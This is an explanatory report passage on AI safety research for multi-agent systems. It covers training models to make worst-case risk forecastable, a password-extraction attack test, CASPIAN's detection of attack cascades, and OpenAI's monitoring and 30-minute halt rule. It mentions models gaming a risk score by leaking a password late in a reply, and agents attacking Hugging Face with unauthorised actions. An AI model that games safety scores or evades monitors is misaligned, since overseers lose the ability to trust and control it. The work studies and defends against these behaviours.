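A firm that can forecast its worst losses can set limits and reserves accordingly, or decide not to use the system. The straight-line method of Jones and colleagues can often make such forecasts, but it fails when real use includes a rare kind of request that was missing from the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) reports that the method underestimated the worst case for all eleven language models tested on real users' toxic messages.

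They change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large pool of requests at random into a small test set and a large set that stands in for real use. They fit a line to the ten highest risk scores in the test set, extend it, and measure how far it misses the highest scores in the large set. Training then adjusts the model to reduce this error.

A model can also become predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one trial without safeguards, the forecast improved, but the highest chance of a harmful answer rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore trains on a score only when the adjustment would lower it.

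In the main test, users tried to make a small Qwen model reveal a secret password. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the requests, so a test set of 44 requests had an 87% chance of containing none. The 891 requests in simulated use almost always included at least one. The training method being tested reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, which makes a typical error almost eight times smaller. Training the model only to keep the password secret reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. Both methods made the worst leaks far less likely.

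The advantage was smaller in a second test, where an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps. The squared error fell by a factor of 14, compared with 15 for ordinary training to do the task well. With a further statistical correction to each forecast, the factors were 52 and 26, respectively.

Schwarzer and Niekum worked with single models of up to 8 billion parameters and a simple game-playing agent, not with teams. The method might work for a simulated supply chain, because one version of the grid experiment needed only the results of sampled games. But training requires far more test cases than forecasting does, and a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer. In the password game, for example, it could reveal the password later in its reply, where the score doesn't measure it. The researchers checked over 8,000 longer replies from each version of a larger model.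 The untrained version leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none.

### Detecting a cascade as it forms

The remedies so far act before or during a decision. Another is to monitor the whole team for signs that a problem is spreading. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) estimates after every turn how strongly each agent influences every other through messages, shared memory, tools and code execution. It puts these estimates in a matrix and calculates the two largest singular values, which measure the strength of the two strongest patterns of influence. One pattern tends to dominate in ordinary teamwork, but in a cascade the second approaches it in strength as agents start to reinforce one another.

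The system therefore tracks the gap:

gap = 1 − (second value ÷ largest value)

If the values go from 10 and 3 to 12 and 9, total influence has grown and the gap has shrunk from 0.7 to 0.25. The system then checks for a strong enough route for the influence to spread, along with either an abrupt change in the pattern or spread across several channels. If it finds both, it raises an alarm at once. Otherwise it watches for 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 turns, counting the current one, and raises the alarm if the signs persist.

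The tests used 558 attack scenarios and 169 harmless ones, each run in four software frameworks. The table gives results for AutoGen, with every method set to raise false alarms on 5% of harmless runs.

| Method | Attacks detected | Detected within five turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model that reads the last ten turns | 61% | 44% |
| Best competing detector based on the agent network | 65% | 52% |
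| CASPIAN | 87% | 79% |

CASPIAN added less than 1% to running time. It correctly identified the agent through which the attack entered in up to 86% of cases, which would help an operator decide what to shut down.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is high for rare events. If one run in 1,000 develops a cascade, then among 100,000 runs the detector would catch 87 of the 100 cascades and raise about 5,000 false alarms. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real, so halting the team at every alarm would mostly interrupt runs that had no cascade.

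Venkatesh and colleagues tested deliberate attacks and measured detection, but not the losses it prevented. Detection helps only if it leads to action. When Xie and colleagues detected false claims but let them through, the share of clean results barely changed.

### Monitoring and halting in practice

In 2026, OpenAI expanded its internal monitoring to cover all training and tests in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above can use tools, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The system checks the models' written reasoning and internal activity, and sends anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can alert staff.

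eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts the process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert was false. The overhaul aims to keep unreleased models from taking unauthorised actions online.

The wider coverage addresses a gap, since the monitors that read written reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. With an immediate alert, a halt after 30 minutes would have limited the agents to about 150 actions at the attack's average pace, compared with 17,600 in total. But in July, the alert that led OpenAI to investigate came eight days after the break-in, so faster detection would have mattered more than a faster halt.

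The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the models it covers. Its benefits are harder to assess because none of these accounts includes a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or an estimate of harm prevented.

### Which causes have a tested remedy

A remedy also needs somebody with the power to apply it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, sorts agent systems by how much common governance they have. A single organisation that runs every agent can impose spending limits, train a shared model or halt the whole team. Companies that run separate agents under agreed rules would have to negotiate such measures. On the open internet, a firm can restrict its own agents but not the others they interact with.

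The table matches causes with remedies for which researchers have measured some effect.

| Cause | Remedy | What the tests measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents overreact or forget goods on order | Spending limit; shared training | Lower average cost; lower worst cost for one model |
| A discussion branches without merging | Deficit-Triggered Integration | More tasks solved |
| False statements spread | Checking claims against trusted records | More clean results with planted errors |
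| Somebody attacks the workflow | Shared risk budget; cascade detection | Fewer successful attacks; earlier alarms |
| Agents share a model's blind spots | Mixing models | Fewer identical answers |

Only the Beer Game tests in the first row measured the worst cost of a run. None of these studies measured how mixing models affects joint failures.

None of these studies tests a remedy for congestion, where agents overwhelm a system by sending too many requests. Request limits and random waiting times are standard in computer networks and would be easy to try. Telling agents about one another from the start might prevent conflict loops and would be equally simple, but these studies did not test it either. OpenAI has deployed monitoring to address imitation, but no published study compares similar agents with and without it.

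Remedies for rare shared faults would be the hardest to test in real use. If a fault makes all 30 agents fail together on 0.2% of days, a firm would need about 1,500 days without such a failure to show with 95% confidence that a remedy had made these failures rarer.
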